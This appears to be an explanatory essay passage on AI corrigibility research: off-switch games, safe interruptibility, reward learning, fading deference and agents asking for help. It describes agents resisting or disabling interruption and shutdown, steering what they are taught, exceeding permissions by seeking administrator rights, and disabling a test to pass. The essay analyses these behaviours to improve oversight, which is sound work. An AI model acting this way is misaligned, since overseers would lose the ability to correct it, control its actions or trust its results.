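In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

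| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

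An uncertainty penalty hardly changes this comparison, because the two policies have nearly equal standard deviations (2.35 and 2.38). If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, always asking would again be an optimal policy. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant ask less often. Their model covers a single decision and assumes that the assistant loses nothing by asking.

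### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns over many episodes learns where people tend to stop it. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Half of its trips outside get no reward, which brings their average to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

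A penalty that includes chance makes this worse. If we compare only the rewards for a trip and for sorting, a robot that maximises its average reward keeps going out as long as people interrupt fewer than 40% of trips. A robot that subtracts one standard deviation stops going out once they interrupt 10%, when a trip averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A purely epistemic penalty would fade once the robot had learned how often it rains.

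The robot may also be able to prevent the interruptions. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a test in which an agent must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends. A button on a slightly longer route disables the interruption. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, so an ordinary reward maximiser gets the highest expected score by pressing the button. Pressing it also removes the random risk of being stopped, so an agent penalised for chance outcomes has a further reason to press it. Rhinehart and colleagues' warning about agents that trap whatever they can't predict applies to overseers too.

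To solve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in the world. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing what would be best without any further interruptions. They prove that this holds for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates each value estimate using the best available next action. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent takes next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a simple change fixes this.

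The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent must also keep trying every action, so the chance that a command to stop takes effect has to start below 1 and approach 1 over time. The result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't protect against damage the agent does early on.

The proof also doesn't cover an agent with an uncertainty penalty. In places where people often interrupt the agent, it seldom carries out its own choice, so its visit counts stay low and its penalty stays high. Like the agent in the two rooms, it may then avoid those places for lack of data, even if the interruptions haven't distorted its reward estimates. This is an inference from the formulas, and no experiment seems to have tested it.

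*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that agents in a group may learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own, and that Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility doesn't naturally extend to this case.

### What the overseer never sees

When an agent avoids a state, its overseer gets little evidence about how it would behave there. Suppose the delivery robot completes 10,000 trips without an accident, and only 3 of them go through the alley. At a 95% confidence level, the overseer can conclude that the accident rate is below about 0.03% on the other routes, but only that it is below 63% in the alley.

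The overseer also can't tell whether the robot is wrong to avoid the alley, because ordinary trips won't show whether the alley is safe and quick. An overseer can send the robot there on purpose, under supervision or in a simulation, but must first know which places it avoids. A list of the states with the highest penalties would be a sensible place to start, if the uncertainty measure is good.

An agent that learns from the shortened recordings Li and colleagues describe may learn to avoid intervention as well as danger. Suppose some recordings end because a robot was about to fall, and others because a supervisor stopped it at a gate for inspection. Neither kind shows what happens next, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid both the fall and the gate.

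Deleting the interrupted recordings doesn't solve this. Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias, and Armstrong says on a Future of Humanity Institute page that deleting histories changes agents' behaviour "in unfortunate ways". For example, deletion can remove the states around each intervention from the data support, which gives a pessimistic agent even more reason to avoid them.

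Correction may be unfamiliar to an agent even if no recordings were cut short. If the data contain no case of a person taking over the controls, a pessimistic agent has no basis for assigning a high value to a takeover. Designers could keep recording during and after each intervention, so that the data show a robot being stopped, waiting and resuming work. By the logic of the survival instinct, being stopped should then count as staying within the data. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes an agent easier to stop.

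### Steering what it learns

An agent that learns its reward from people while acting on it can influence what they teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The child can get a reward of 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother. The agent steers towards the reward that is easiest to maximise, which may not be the one that is easiest to become certain about.

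The agent may also prefer not to ask. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south and the father one step to the west. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks, it treats banker and doctor as equally likely to be the right career. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope earns 0.7. The agent values going straight for the money at 4.9, which is half of the 10 it would receive if banker were right, minus 0.1 for the step. It learned to take the money without asking, and its true reward was −0.1.

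A dislike of uncertainty could fix this. Taking the money without asking has a standard deviation of 5 under the agent's beliefs, while asking removes the uncertainty. The agent would ask if λ were above 0.84.

But the same penalty could lead the agent to ask the wrong person, because it favours answers the agent can already predict. Suppose the child can ask the father, who is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", or a friend who always says "teacher", which is worth 4. Asking the father is worth 5.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. With λ above a third, the child asks the friend. Both calculations extend Armstrong and colleagues' example, and neither has been tested in an experiment.

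They propose making the reward depend on facts that the agent can't change. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. If the agent is told instead to maximise what someone *would* have written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by writing a message. In the grid, an agent that learned from what the mother would have said went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

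*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that such methods can take a lot of computing power. They also leave the agent with a reason to seek information about the user's wishes, which is usually good but could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. An uncertainty penalty would plausibly strengthen that incentive.

A more basic problem is that protecting the learning process from the agent's influence can conflict with correcting the agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify this process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. Designers who want to rule out steering therefore have to decide much more in advance, when they know least about what will go wrong.

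### Deference that fades

An agent that defers because it is unsure may stop deferring once it has learned enough. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that the prospect of learning weakens deference even before the agent learns anything.

Suppose an agent thinks that people want one of two very different things. If it pursues a compromise now, the result is worth 0.5 on average. If it lets people switch it off, they pursue what they want themselves, less skilfully than the agent could, and the result is worth 0.7. If these are its only options, the agent should accept being switched off. But if it can avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows what they want, and then pursue that, the result may be worth 0.9. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

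Arbital explains why stopping the agent from learning fails. The agent defers only if it thinks that people's actions reflect what they want, and if they do, it can learn from watching those actions. If the agent thinks nothing can settle what people want, it averages over the possibilities and acts as if it were certain of that average.

An uncertainty penalty could speed up the process by rewarding the agent for removing the uncertainty that made it defer. This claim also rests only on argument, and it applies mainly to agents that can keep learning and plan far ahead. An offline agent with fixed data can't resolve its uncertainty this way.

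Agents that are uncertain about what people want may defer to them less as they learn more. The Alignment Forum post *Updated deference is not a strong argument* disputes how much this counts against building such agents. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the disagreement is about the need for a learning method that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. He says designers still need one, because uncertainty alone doesn't keep an agent correctable once all the evidence is in. If they have one, fading deference does no harm, because the agent ends up wanting the right thing. Many researchers expect such a method to be very hard to find, and had hoped that a correctable agent would let them manage without it.

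Deference can also fail much earlier. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result of the off-switch game holds only if the agent's uncertainty is well calibrated and the human's decisions are sufficiently rational. It cites work by Carey showing that an uncertain agent may still resist correction if it starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality. It also describes a proposal by Thornley that doesn't rely on uncertainty about the objective. The agent would instead have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so it would gain nothing by delaying shutdown.

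### Asking instead of avoiding

Many of these problems arise because the agent avoids states where it is uncertain. A designer can instead use the same measure of uncertainty to decide when the agent should ask for help. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* acts alone in states close to those it has already asked about and asks for help everywhere else. The agent can then enter unfamiliar states, and each question shows the overseer where the agent is unsure.

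*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) requires the agent to ask for help less often over time, as with Cohen and Hutter's agent, and to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor. The second requirement is demanding because the chances of surviving each step multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. As the agent asks less often, the overseer has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

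Designers can ask a language model to rate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent must rate from 0 to 1 how much the user's request leaves open, and it must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set threshold. This rating measures uncertainty about the request, not about the agent's value estimates.

A model's stated uncertainty carries some information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that had to place pieces as a partner instructed. All three models examined asked more questions about images when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But this signal was too weak to separate right placements from wrong ones reliably, so a model that asked whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold would both ask needless questions and miss mistakes.

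Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than users interrupt it, according to a 2026 Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as users interrupt it, according to a summary on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. These counts don't show whether it asks at the right moments.

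Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They altered 300 database and programming tasks so that three to five necessary facts in each were missing, vague or contradictory. The agent usually discovers these problems only while working, and it can ask a simulated human, who answers only questions about them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

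| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: must ask | Programming: all facts given | Programming: must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. They failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps. Gemini asked about 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Some agents didn't notice the gap, while others noticed they were unsure and carried on anyway. A better measure of uncertainty would help only the first group.

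Training can make a model better at asking about missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for covering the gaps while asking few irrelevant questions. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one of the two kinds of task also helped on the other. The reward discourages asking about everything, so an agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. However, the reward requires someone to know in advance what is missing.

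Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models programming tasks and introduced faults into the environment, such as a folder that the agent had no permission to change. In runs with faults that only outside help could fix, the agents had enough evidence of this 98.6% of the time, yet about a third continued until they ran out of steps. One agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, could tell by its fifth step that it needed a person, but it then tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the test it was supposed to pass.

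Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, and telling them this was acceptable, cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after the evidence was in from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents also handed over a few problems needlessly. They had no uncertainty penalty, but the results suggest that agents will ask for help reliably only if asking is an acceptable outcome. Designers who penalise doubt without offering that outcome may get empty answers, like those from the models that learned to fail predictably.

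Training could also undermine a threshold on stated uncertainty. If questions lower an agent's reward, it can learn to report a number just below the threshold and continue without asking. This is a conjecture, but models have learned to misuse stated confidence in a similar way. A trigger outside the model is harder to influence. Chen and colleagues built one for a model that rarely used the handover tool. When the results of the agent's commands matched a known fault, simple rules prompted it to review the remaining work. After someone repaired the environment, the agent solved 21.8% of tasks with this monitor and 7.6% without it.
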